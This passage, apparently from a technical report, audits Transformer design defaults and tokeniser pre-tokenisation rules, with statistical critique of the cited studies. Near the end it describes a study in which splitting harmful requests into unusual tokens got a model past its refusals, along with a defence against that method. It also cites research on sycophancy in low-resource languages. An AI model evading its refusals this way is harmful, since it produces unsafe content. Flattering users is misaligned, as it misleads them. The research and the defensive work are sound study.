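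The paper gives no reason for the improvement, saying only "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. A missing explanation matters less to an auditor than a missing test, and SwiGLU had a good test. But Shazeer ran it on a model that filled gaps in text, using an optimiser called Adafactor, so in 2020 the design belonged under *tested once elsewhere*.

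### The 2021 audit

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021), a Google study, tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer against a baseline with 223 million parameters. The team kept the training settings the same for nearly every variant. They pretrained each variant in full once and repeated the first eighth of training five times to measure noise.

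Most changes brought no meaningful gain. Those that did were mostly minor, added parameters or slowed the model down, or originated in the codebase the audit used. RMSNorm lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821 and made training 5 percent faster. SwiGLU lowered it to 1.789, but this was hardly independent confirmation, since Shazeer had used the same model family and training task in 2020 and also co-wrote the audit.

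A codebase contains many small decisions that papers leave out, such as how large the starting weights are. Someone who develops an idea in one codebase adapts it to those decisions, perhaps without noticing. The idea may then fail in another codebase even if other researchers copy its formula correctly. To rule out coding mistakes, Fedus and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

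### The 2026 audit

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They tested 19 changes against a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline, built in the style of Llama 2 with all five parts in the table above. Every model trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and its score was its average accuracy on 12 standard tests. The researchers ran the baseline with three seeds to see how much that average varies by chance.

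They expressed each result as a distance from the baseline's mean, measured in standard deviations of the baseline's score. For Softpick, a change to the attention weights, this gives

$$z=\frac{0.4922-0.4829}{0.00208}=4.47$$

Softpick subtracts $1/n$ from each softmax weight, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and sets negative results to zero. With four tokens and weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first stays above zero, at 0.35. The model can therefore ignore a token completely, which it can't do with ordinary softmax.

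| Change | What it alters | Score at 1.2B | $z$ | Difference from baseline at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Attention weights | 0.4922 | +4.5 | +0.010 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises after the feed-forward part | 0.4896 | +3.2 | Diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the inputs to attention scores | 0.4882 | +2.5 | +0.014 |
| ReLU² | Feed-forward part without a gate | 0.4878 | +2.4 | +0.009 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Two changes together | 0.4863 | +1.6 | +0.017 |
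| GeGLU | Gate function | 0.4834 | +0.2 | Not run |
| Baseline | | 0.4829 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerScale | Residual connection | 0.4738 | −4.4 | Not run |
| Hyper-connections | Residual connection | 0.4626 | −9.8 | Diverged |
| Attention residuals | Residual connection | 0.4218 | −29.5 | −0.067 |
| Scalable softmax | Attention weights | 0.4208 | −29.9 | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Attention weights | 0.3217 | −77.7 | −0.180 |

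Seven of the 19 changes scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, six scored above that range, and six scored below it. But running 19 tests at the usual 5 percent level gives a 62 percent chance of at least one false positive even if none of the changes has any effect. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. After the correction, only Softpick and HybridNorm were still significantly better than the baseline, and five changes were still significantly worse.

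The researchers then trained 13 of the designs, including the baseline, with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm diverged, meaning that its calculations produced invalid numbers, on all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of normalising after a part, which gets worse as layers are added. Scalable softmax and hyper-connections also diverged, each on the one seed tried.

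The seven promising changes that finished training all beat the 3B baseline, but they were all compared with the same single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, every change would look good. The average gain from the seven changes rose from 0.005 at 1.2B to 0.012 at 3B. They may help larger models more, but a low baseline score at 3B would produce the same pattern.

SwiGLU did fairly well in the audit. GeGLU was no better at 1.2B, and ReLU²'s advantage did not hold after the correction. The choice between SwiGLU and GeGLU looks close to arbitrary, since the two performed almost equally in all three studies.

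### How little three seeds reveal

Every $z$ in the table depends on the figure 0.00208, which comes from three runs. Three runs give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores vary according to a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for the true value $\sigma$, given an estimate $s$, is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{7.38}}\le\sigma\le s\sqrt{\frac{2}{0.0506}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.52\,s\le\sigma\le 6.28\,s$$

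The constants come from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The true spread could be anywhere from 0.0011 to 0.013, which would put Softpick's $z$ anywhere from 8.6 down to 0.7.

The audit's main significance test treats 0.00208 as exact. A test that allows for the uncertainty (a $t$-test with two degrees of freedom) gives Softpick's first run a $p$-value of about 0.06 before any correction, and HybridNorm's about 0.11. Under this test, only three of the 19 results survive a Bonferroni correction, and all three are failures: sigmoid attention, scalable softmax and attention residuals.

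Zhao and colleagues trained Softpick with two more seeds, which strengthened the evidence from its first run. The new runs scored 0.4905 and 0.4931, while the baseline's best run scored 0.4853. Their test on the three pairs of runs gives $p=0.0053$, which rises to 0.10 when multiplied by 19 to correct for multiple comparisons. They argue that this test needs no correction because it concerns a single method. But they picked Softpick for extra runs because it was one of the strongest performers, so some correction is appropriate.

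The auditor can estimate the noise better by pooling the nine runs of the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm, assuming that all three vary by the same amount. With pooling, the corrected $p$-value for Softpick is about 0.01, so Softpick is probably a real improvement of just under one percentage point. HybridNorm does not pass even with pooling, and the evidence for it at 1.2B is one run.

The main text says that each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, but the appendix says that the order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the measured spread leaves out one source of noise, and the true spread is probably larger.

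### The incumbent's advantage

The audit's biggest weakness is that it trained every design with the baseline's settings: the usual AdamW constants, weight decay and clipping threshold, and a peak learning rate of 0.0003. An alternative that failed might be a bad idea, or it might have needed a different learning rate.

Let $L_A(s)$ be the loss of the default design with settings $s$, and $L_B(s)$ the loss of its rival. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the best settings for each, then

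$$L_B(s_A)-L_A(s_A)=\big[L_B(s_B)-L_A(s_A)\big]+\big[L_B(s_A)-L_B(s_B)\big]$$

The left side is the result measured with a shared recipe. The first bracket is the comparison on equal terms, and the second is the penalty to the rival from using another method's settings. That penalty can never be negative, and it can be larger than the effect under study. For ZClip in the clipping re-test, the penalty was 0.10, while the lead at the default's best learning rate was 0.03.

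Changing the architecture can also shift the best settings. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that a new network design, together with a switch to Muon, raised the best learning rate and batch size enough that the team recalculated both.

The baseline may not have had its best settings either. Zhao and colleagues don't describe searching for a better learning rate, and their rate of 0.0003 is less than a tenth of the rates that worked best for Wen and colleagues on somewhat smaller models. The formula assumes a well-tuned default, and without one the bias could go in either direction. A change that mainly makes higher learning rates safe would also have had little chance to help at such a low rate.

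Both teams anticipated the objection. Fedus and colleagues replied that a useful improvement should work without special tuning, and that if settings were the problem, a few rivals should have happened to work well with the ones they were given. They also made 25 attempts to improve one failed method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two attempts helped, and its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary Transformer's 2.18. Zhao and colleagues add that tuning each method separately would bring back the confusion their design removes, and that QK-Norm and Softpick succeeded without such tuning.

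The reply is reasonable for a developer who wants to add a part to an existing recipe without retuning, because retuning costs money. But it does not address whether the default would win on equal terms, which is the question about lock-in. Giving every design the same tuning budget, as the better optimiser studies do, would compare them without favouring the default. Testing five learning rates for each of 20 designs at 1.2 billion parameters would take 100 runs, about four times as many as the audit used.

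If the baseline was well tuned, the bias makes the audit's positive results more convincing, because those changes won despite a disadvantage. A negative result shows only that the change is a poor drop-in replacement for that recipe.

### When a failed test is a test of something else

The three residual variants that did badly look different when their results are compared with their developers' own reports. Tuning probably doesn't explain the poor results of hyper-connections, the best documented of the three.

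An ordinary network carries one list of numbers per token from layer to layer. Hyper-connections carry several in parallel, usually four, known as streams. If $X$ holds the streams and $F$ is an attention or feed-forward part, then

$$X_{\text{next}}=HX+w\,F(r^{\top}X)$$

where $r$ sets how much the part reads from each stream, $w$ sets how much of its output goes to each stream, and the matrix $H$ mixes the streams. All three are learned.

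Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure partly to scale, writing that the developers' gains came from a model with 671 billion parameters. But *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, reported gains on ordinary models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. With four streams, validation loss fell from 2.811 to 2.781 in the smaller model and from 2.581 to 2.559 in the larger. Hyper-connections achieved these gains with the baseline's training settings.

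The audit tested a simplified version of the method because its shared code did not give the method access to what each part reads. The researchers replaced the learned reading and mixing with a running average of past outputs. When Zhu and colleagues froze the reading and mixing weights in their own 1B model, the gain shrank from 0.030 to 0.009, so the audit removed the components responsible for about 70 percent of the benefit. It also trained on 23 billion tokens, compared with 500 billion in the original experiments. The result is evidence against the simplified version but provides little evidence about the published method.

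Later studies support the published method at larger scale. Without constraints, the mixing matrices can amplify a signal as it passes through the layers, and in one of DeepSeek's models the amplification peaked at a factor of about 3,000. Xie and colleagues limited it to about 1.6 with a version called mHC, which forces every row and column of $H$ to add up to 1. In a 27-billion-parameter model, mHC lowered the loss by 0.021 compared with ordinary residual connections and raised the score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 43.8 to 51.0.

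Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, took the method apart in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for any token:

| Reading and writing weights | Mixing | Loss | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | Constrained (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
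| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Fixed | Constrained | 1.678 | 52.5 |

Either learned reading and writing or free mixing alone provides most of the gain. Constrained mixing, the feature that gives mHC its name, adds almost nothing. In a model with 30 billion parameters, mHC raised the average on 14 benchmarks from 59.3 to 62.9, and a version without mixing reached 62.8. Zhang and colleagues have an interest in promoting their own simplified design, but all of these models used the same training settings.

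Several developers have now replaced the ordinary residual connection. *DeepSeek-V4* uses mHC, and the Qwen team uses four streams without mixing. A preview of Tencent's Hy4 does the same, according to Zhang and colleagues, who work at Tencent. The ordinary residual connection now belongs under *contradicted by later tests*. Its replacement also needs scrutiny, because teams that copy mHC in full are copying a constraint that seems to contribute little. mHC adds less than 1 percent to the arithmetic but 7 to 27 percent to training time, because the chips have to move four streams in and out of memory.

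Attention residuals, which let each layer take a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum, raise a different doubt. Zhao and colleagues report that they checked their code line by line against the original paper, *Depth Memory* (2026). But their formula divides each score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the network, before softmax turns the scores into weights, and the original formula does not. At a width of 2,048, the divisor is about 45. If two layers' scores differ by 2, the original formula gives one layer 7.4 times the weight of the other, while the audit's gives it only 1.05 times. The audit's model would have had to learn scores about 45 times as large to be equally selective.

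*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the original method in a third way, as averaging running totals rather than separate outputs. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong or refer to another variant. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that groups layers into blocks. The audit's result for attention residuals is among its clearest statistically, but it is unclear which method the result applies to.

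LayerScale is the idea most likely to have suffered from a lack of tuning. It multiplies each part's output by learned factors that start at 0.0001, so every part is almost switched off when training begins. Its inventors, who worked on images, adjusted the starting value together with the other settings. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their run was too short for the parts to recover, but they did not try another starting value.

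An auditor who reads that a rival method failed should check its code before its settings. The appendix describing how the researchers adapted the method can matter more than the table of results.

### Loss, accuracy and behaviour

The 2021 audit relied heavily on loss. Zhao and colleagues chose accuracy as their main measure, and two of the changes that failed in their tests show that loss can be a poor guide to it. Sigmoid attention scores each earlier token separately, so its weights need not add up to 1. Its loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. Scalable softmax had a higher loss, 3 percent above the baseline's, but its accuracy was only 6 points lower.

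These losses were 0.058 and 0.074 nats worse than the baseline's. Those gaps are larger than most of the gains that inventors report for new designs, so comparing losses would have flagged both changes as worse. But the size of the gap was a poor measure of the damage. Attention residuals had a loss gap of 0.33 nats, more than four times that of scalable softmax, yet both lost 6 points.

The audit's results for individual tasks do not quite match these totals. With sigmoid attention, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 42 percent to almost zero, and the other 11 tasks each lost 3 to 8 points. Those losses would average 6 to 11 points, not 16. The losses described for scalable softmax, about 2 points on nearly every task, are also too small to match its total. Even the smaller figures are far larger than the measured noise, so the general finding probably stands.

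Only one of the 12 tasks, TruthfulQA, is close to a safety test. It uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. The audit gives exact TruthfulQA scores only for the baseline, and a single task is much noisier than an average of 12. When the researchers retrained the baseline on different chips, the average score changed by 0.01 points, but the score on one reading test changed by 2.9. Neither audit measured refusals, toxicity or misaligned choices, and Zhao and colleagues' models had no safety training to test.

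The Qwen team's work comes closest to providing controlled behavioural evidence. In three of every four layers, its network replaces attention with a mechanism that needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text. The team removed rotary positions from the remaining attention layers, which made little difference during pretraining. After post-training, however, the model without rotary positions was much more likely to generate text endlessly.

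Endless output is a reliability fault rather than a refusal to behave safely, and the result concerns one unusual architecture. But it shows that a change to the network can pass every check during pretraining and still alter what the finished model does. The same team found that limiting each block to two of the four residual streams barely raised the loss at first but did more harm as training went on.

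Rotary positions and the residual connection are therefore good candidates for a direct safety test, with repeated pretraining runs and identical safety training for the models being compared. The auditor should also check whether any written reasoning stays readable. Matching the models by loss matters most for hyper-connections, because they make models more capable.

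## Re-testing the tokeniser

A trained model's weights fit only one vocabulary, so teams tend to keep the tokeniser they start with. As a result, widely used models still have a splitting rule from GPT-2 that breaks up words in Hindi, Thai and many other languages.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which began as a method for compressing files. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes, which are the units computers use to store text. The algorithm finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a training text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

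Suppose the training text contains "that" five times, "than" three times and "hat" twice:

| Merge | Count of the pair | "that" | "than" | "hat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | t·h·a·t | t·h·a·n | h·a·t |
| h + a | 10 | t·ha·t | t·ha·n | ha·t |
| t + ha | 8 | tha·t | tha·n | ha·t |
| tha + t | 5 | that | tha·n | ha·t |

After three merges, the most common word takes one token and the others take two. The tokeniser can represent every language because all text consists of bytes, but it represents a language efficiently only if that language's common words have become vocabulary entries.

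A pre-tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces, usually words, and the algorithm then merges units only within each piece. This keeps the vocabulary from filling up with tokens such as "of the", but no later step can undo a cut in the wrong place.

### GPT-2's rule and the word "Nepali"

GPT-2's pre-tokeniser defines a word as a run of letters, written as the regular expression `\p{L}+`. This works for English, but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code and a class, doesn't class every part of a word as a letter.

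Most South Asian languages, and several in Southeast Asia, use a type of script called an abugida. Each consonant letter has a built-in vowel, and a writer who wants a different vowel attaches a sign to the consonant. Unicode classes these signs as marks, so GPT-2's rule ends the word at each one. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, illustrate this with नेपाली, the word "Nepali" in its own script. The numbers below show which piece each character falls into under three rules:

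| Character | Sound | Unicode class | GPT-2's rule | Later variant | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| न | na | Letter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ◌े | e | Mark | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| प | pa | Letter | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ◌ा | ā | Mark | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ल | la | Letter | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| ◌ी | ī | Mark | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The later variant lets a piece begin with one character that is neither a letter nor a number, so a vowel sign can join the consonant after it. The repaired rule, `[\p{L}\p{M}]+`, matches marks as well as letters, so it keeps the word whole.

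A larger vocabulary can't compensate for the extra cuts. Let $P(s)$ be the pieces that the pre-tokeniser makes from a text $s$, and $T(s)$ the final tokens. Each piece starts as one or more units. A merge replaces two neighbouring units in the same piece with one, so every piece still contains at least one unit when merging stops. Since no token crosses from one piece to another,

$$|T(s)|\ge|P(s)|$$

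for any vocabulary and any training text. GPT-2's rule therefore costs at least six tokens for "Nepali". On a standard set of translated sentences, it makes 4.67 pieces per Nepali word, and the repaired rule makes 1.14.

Regmi and colleagues ran into this limit while building a tokeniser for Nepali and English. It produced about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed that the training text contained too little Nepali, added more, and saw no improvement. They later varied the Nepali share from 5 to 95 percent. With GPT-2's rule, the count fell only from 4.84 to 4.76 tokens per word. With the repaired rule, it fell from 1.97 to 1.47.

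An auditor can use the same check on other settings. If a measurement barely changes when its supposed cause does, something else is probably keeping it stable.

### What the repair gains

To measure the effect of the rule alone, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenisers that differed only in whether a word could contain marks. Both tokenisers in a pair had 65,536 vocabulary entries and were trained on the same 2,000 megabytes of text, half of it English. They started with Nepali, then chose four more languages with a wide range of predicted effects before training any tokenisers for those languages.

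| Language | Lower limit, GPT-2's rule | Tokens per word, GPT-2's rule | Tokens per word, repaired rule | Extra tokens for English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 | 1.6% |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 | 2.2% |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 | 2.1% |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 | 2.2% |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 | 2.4% |

With GPT-2's rule, every result came within 2.2 percent of the lower limit, so an auditor can predict the damage by counting pieces, without training anything. If a model can read 8,192 tokens at once, a user could give it about 1,700 Nepali words with the first tokeniser and 5,200 with the second.

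Keeping Nepali words whole makes the tokeniser slightly less efficient on English, because they compete with English words for vocabulary entries. This happens even though both rules cut English text in exactly the same places. The penalty for English was 0.25 percent when Nepali made up 5 percent of the training text, and 11 percent when it made up 95 percent. A tokeniser for many languages would give Nepali much less than half of the training text, so both the benefit and the penalty would usually be smaller than in the table.

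In a comparison of 26 languages, GPT-2's rule increased the number of pieces in all 17 that use abugidas, by a factor of 1.47 in Tibetan and 9.02 in Thai. The Thai figure overstates the harm because Thai writers don't put spaces between words. The repaired rule therefore leaves pieces averaging about 24 characters, few of which would ever become single tokens.

Arabic and Hebrew look safe in an ordinary test because modern writers usually leave out the vowel marks. Restoring the marks in a sample sentence multiplied the number of pieces by 6.5 in Arabic and 6.1 in Hebrew. Scripture, poetry, dictionaries and language textbooks often include the marks, so an auditor who tests only news text will miss the problem.

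### How common the rule is

Regmi and colleagues also checked the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Of the 1,345 text-generation models they could classify, 63.3 percent had a letters-only rule, and these accounted for 72.5 percent of downloads over 30 days. Many of the models are copies or fine-tuned versions of the same few, but the rule also appeared in 52.9 percent of the distinct tokenisers. The rule does no harm in a model that handles only English, but 67.9 percent of the 78 models whose descriptions list an affected language had it too.

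The census counts GPT-2's original rule and the later variant together. Among the most common patterns across all types of model, the original appeared in 325 repositories and the variant in 756. The variant splits words into fewer pieces, so the lower limit of 4.67 tokens per Nepali word doesn't apply to it, and the Llama 3 tokeniser, which uses it, can average 3.76. Most models with a letters-only rule therefore have a milder form of the problem than the one measured in the matched pairs.

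Many developers probably never chose the rule. Hugging Face's tokeniser library applies GPT-2's pattern in its ByteLevel component unless the configuration sets `use_regex` to false. Most configuration files, including GPT-2's own, leave this field out, and the library then defaults to true. An auditor who reads a missing field as "off" will clear a tokeniser that has the problem. Loading the tokeniser, giving it a word with several vowel signs and counting the pieces is a safer test.

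OpenAI has since repaired its own rule. The tokeniser for GPT-4o, called o200k, accepts marks inside words and averages 2.32 tokens per Nepali word, compared with 6.98 for the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Alibaba also replaced the letters-only rule in Qwen3 with a repaired one in Qwen3.5. A developer starting a new model can make this change without extra training, but anyone who fine-tunes an older model inherits the old rule with the weights, which is a clear case of lock-in.

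Repairing the rule is not enough without suitable training text. DeepSeek-V3's tokeniser has a repaired rule but still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, more than Llama 3's, because it was trained on little text in Nepali's script. For languages that use abugidas, GPT-2's rule belongs under *contradicted by later tests*. The two rules split ordinary text in the Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese scripts identically.

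### Why bits per byte is not neutral

Fewer tokens make a model cheaper to run, but they don't necessarily make it better. To test that, Regmi and colleagues trained three models with 268 million parameters. They could not compare the usual loss per token, because the tokenisers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. They used bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text:

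$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}$$

After 4 billion training tokens, the model with the repaired rule scored 0.3899 on Nepali text and the model with GPT-2's rule scored 0.4080. Lower is better, so the repair improved the score by 4.43 percent with the same amount of compute.

Researchers often describe bits per byte as independent of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it is not. Consider an untrained model that gives all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Every token then costs $\log_2 V$ bits, and the model's score is

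$$\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary reduces the first factor and increases the second, but the two changes don't cancel. On English web text, the untrained model with the best score has a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, even though none of the untrained models has learned anything.

The same calculation works for the Nepali models. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 65,536 entries has a loss of 16 bits per token. GPT-2's rule gives about 3.81 bytes per Nepali token and the repaired rule gives 11.53.

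| | GPT-2's rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained (calculated) | 4.20 | 1.39 |
| Trained at equal computing cost | 0.4080 | 0.3899 |
| Trained on the same text | 0.3925 | 0.3899 |

The repaired tokeniser thus gives its model an enormous head start before training. Training removes most of the gap, but the scores can't show how much of the remaining 4.43 percent comes from the head start and how much from better learning.

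Subtracting the untrained scores doesn't solve the problem. By that measure, the model with GPT-2's rule improved by 3.79 bits per byte and the other by only 1.00, so the worse tokeniser would win. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can satisfy three reasonable demands together:

- Only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
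- Untrained models with different tokenisers tie.

Suppose the true probabilities matched the predictions of untrained model A. The first demand then requires A to beat any model that makes different predictions. One such model uses A's tokeniser but makes the same predictions as untrained model B. The second demand requires B to score the same as this copy, so A must also beat B. Neither A nor B has learned anything, so this result violates the third demand. Bits per byte meets the first two demands but not the third.

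The third model in the Nepali experiment helps explain the 4.43 percent gain. It used GPT-2's rule but trained until it had processed the same text as the model with the repaired rule. This took 1.59 times as much compute and improved its score from 0.4080 to 0.3925, or 3.8 percent. So most of the gain from the repair comes from fitting more text into each token, which is a real saving for a developer with a fixed budget.

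The remaining difference between 0.3925 and 0.3899 is about 0.7 percent. Regmi and colleagues argue that its direction is informative because the repaired model did better with less computing, whereas on English, which both rules split identically, the model with more computing did better. But they ran each model only once, and in Kirouane's small models, changing the seed alone moved the loss by up to about 0.5 percent. Measuring in bits per byte may also favour the repaired tokeniser. The evidence that the repair helps a model learn more from the same text is therefore weak.

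A better bits-per-byte score also doesn't guarantee better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with task scores for 85 tokenisers, each paired with the same network design and training documents. The correlation was −0.30 for school mathematics problems, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for grammar. Even the strongest correlation explains less than a tenth of the variation in task scores.

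Multiple-choice tests show one reason. The number of bits a model needs to encode a correct answer depends on how likely it is to give any of the listed options, and on how likely it is to pick the right one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second part. In all 16 comparisons of released models, most of the difference between tokenisers came from the first. Regmi and colleagues did not test their models on tasks, so nobody knows whether the repaired model would answer Nepali questions more accurately.

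### Tokenisers compared with the rest of the recipe fixed

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) compared tokenisers by the accuracy of models trained with them. They trained 14 models of about 1 billion parameters on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Each model used a different existing tokeniser but had the same architecture and number of training tokens. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embeddings in each model.

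The researchers then gave the models easy questions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways, for example by adding typing errors, leaving out accents or using a foreign keyboard. They measured how much accuracy each model lost as a share of its original accuracy, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent counts as 0.25.

| Tokeniser | Average loss | Optional accents and vowel marks | Noise in languages other than English |
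|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| BLOOM | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| ByT5 (bytes only) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

TokenMonster had the lowest average loss of accuracy, with a vocabulary of only 32,000 entries learned from English text. However, its model was less accurate on the unaltered questions, so it had less accuracy to lose. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it does well because it splits a word the same way in different contexts, whereas many tokenisers use one token for "hello" and another for "hello" after a space. Making the model larger helped little. With the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, the average loss of accuracy was 0.26 at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 at 7 billion.

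GPT-4o's tokeniser has the repaired rule but lost more accuracy than GPT-2's on optional accents and vowel marks. This is at most weak evidence against the repair, because the two tokenisers also differ in vocabulary size and training text, and the test includes no South Asian language. But it shows that counting tokens per word can't replace testing a model on the text its users write.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran a larger study covering more languages, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained 123 models with 54 tokenisers and scored each of 31 languages separately. Changing the tokeniser affected every language's score more than changing the seed did. The languages with the least training text tended to be the most sensitive to the tokeniser. Averaging over all languages or testing only in English can therefore hide the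 largest effects.

When Meister and colleagues tried to help the languages with little text by giving them a larger share of the tokeniser's training data, those languages' scores got worse. Tamil received the largest share in one experiment, and its score worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than any other language's. The model probably saw too little Tamil to learn what the additional tokens meant. In models trained on no document more than once, the deterioration was about half as large.

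The objection from Schaeffer and Koyejo also applies to these scores, because Meister and colleagues treat bits per byte as neutral. They also measured accuracy on a grammar test in 24 of the languages, and the choice of tokeniser changed accuracy by more than seed noise in 21. Tokenisers that used more tokens per word in a language tended to do worse on both measures. That fits the case against GPT-2's rule, but it is a correlation across tokenisers that differ in many ways.

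A model can also avoid the problem by reading bytes directly. ByT5's vocabulary has only 259 entries, so it needs no splitting rule, and a typing error changes a few bytes without altering how the rest of the word is split. In TokSuite it lost the least accuracy on English spelling mistakes, but its average was no better than BLOOM's.

Byte-level models need much longer sequences for the same text. A budget of 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5 and 471 with Gemma 2's tokeniser. The increase is also uneven across languages, because each character in the Nepali script takes three bytes. In figures from Regmi and colleagues, a Nepali word averages about 18 bytes and an English word about 6, so a byte-level model would need about three times as many tokens for a Nepali word. Newer designs learn to group bytes into longer units during training. TokSuite leaves them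 out because they also change the network, which makes a controlled comparison difficult.

### Refusals can depend on how text is split

A tokeniser normally splits a text in one standard way, and the model trains on that version. But the vocabulary usually allows many other ways to split the same text. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) studies what happens when a model receives a harmful request split in one of these unfamiliar ways.

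When a harmful request is split into tokens differently, the model often still interprets it correctly but no longer refuses it. OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to 40 percent of 200 harmful requests when the splits were deliberately chosen. This requires control over the tokens that the model receives, which downloadable models and some programming interfaces allow but ordinary chat doesn't.

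To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, one to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and another to identify the topic. The harm classifier recognised every harmful request in the test with the standard split, but only 32 percent with the chosen splits. The topic classifier's score fell less, from 76 to 59 percent. The internal signal that leads to refusal was therefore more fragile than the signal for the topic.

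Wolf and colleagues reduced the problem with consistency training. A frozen copy of the model receives a prompt in its standard form, and the model in training receives the same prompt split into tokens in other ways. Training penalises any difference between their outputs. In OLMo-2-7B, this cut the rate of unsafe answers from 40 to 2 percent. The training prompts had to include harmful requests, because harmless ones alone reduced the rate only to about 32 percent.

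The treatment has drawbacks. OLMo-2-7B lost 3.9 points on a test of general knowledge and 3.3 on school mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 2.4 and 7.5 points on the same tests and 21.6 on following instructions, and it refused more harmless requests. The training also made OLMo-2-7B more vulnerable to a different type of attack, one that adds text to the prompt, whose success rate rose from 66 to 82 percent. Another version of the training, which matches the models' internal activity instead of their outputs, lowered that rate to 46 percent but damaged the smaller models' abilities more.

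The exact rates depend on the automatic judge. In a hand-checked sample, about 30 percent of the answers it labelled unsafe were not harmful compliance. A second judge gave lower rates throughout but also showed that consistency training helped.

### Whether poor splitting weakens safety in low-resource languages

This result may not apply to Nepali, because Wolf and colleagues used splits that were absent from the model's training data. Nepali words are normally split at each vowel sign, and the model was trained on that split in every Nepali text.

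Many models are less safe in languages with little training text. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) links this to the tokeniser. The researchers tested six models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities of two prepared replies, one that agreed and one that refused or disagreed. The agreeing reply was more probable 21 to 37 percent of the time in languages with plenty of training text, and 35 to 57 percent of the time in those with almost none. They report that sycophancy rises with the number of tokens per word.

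The study calls this causal evidence, but it did not change any model's tokeniser. Languages that need many tokens per word usually also have little training text, and either could be the cause. One of the models, Sarvam-M, did well in Indian languages, but its developers had provided both a suitable tokeniser and extra data for them. All six averages also moved closer to 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing between two replies, so some of the change may have come from models failing to understand the prompt. Guessing can't explain everything, because in the worst cases models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70 percent of the time. The study also found less sycophancy in languages written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, which makes it less likely that GPT-2's rule is the main cause.

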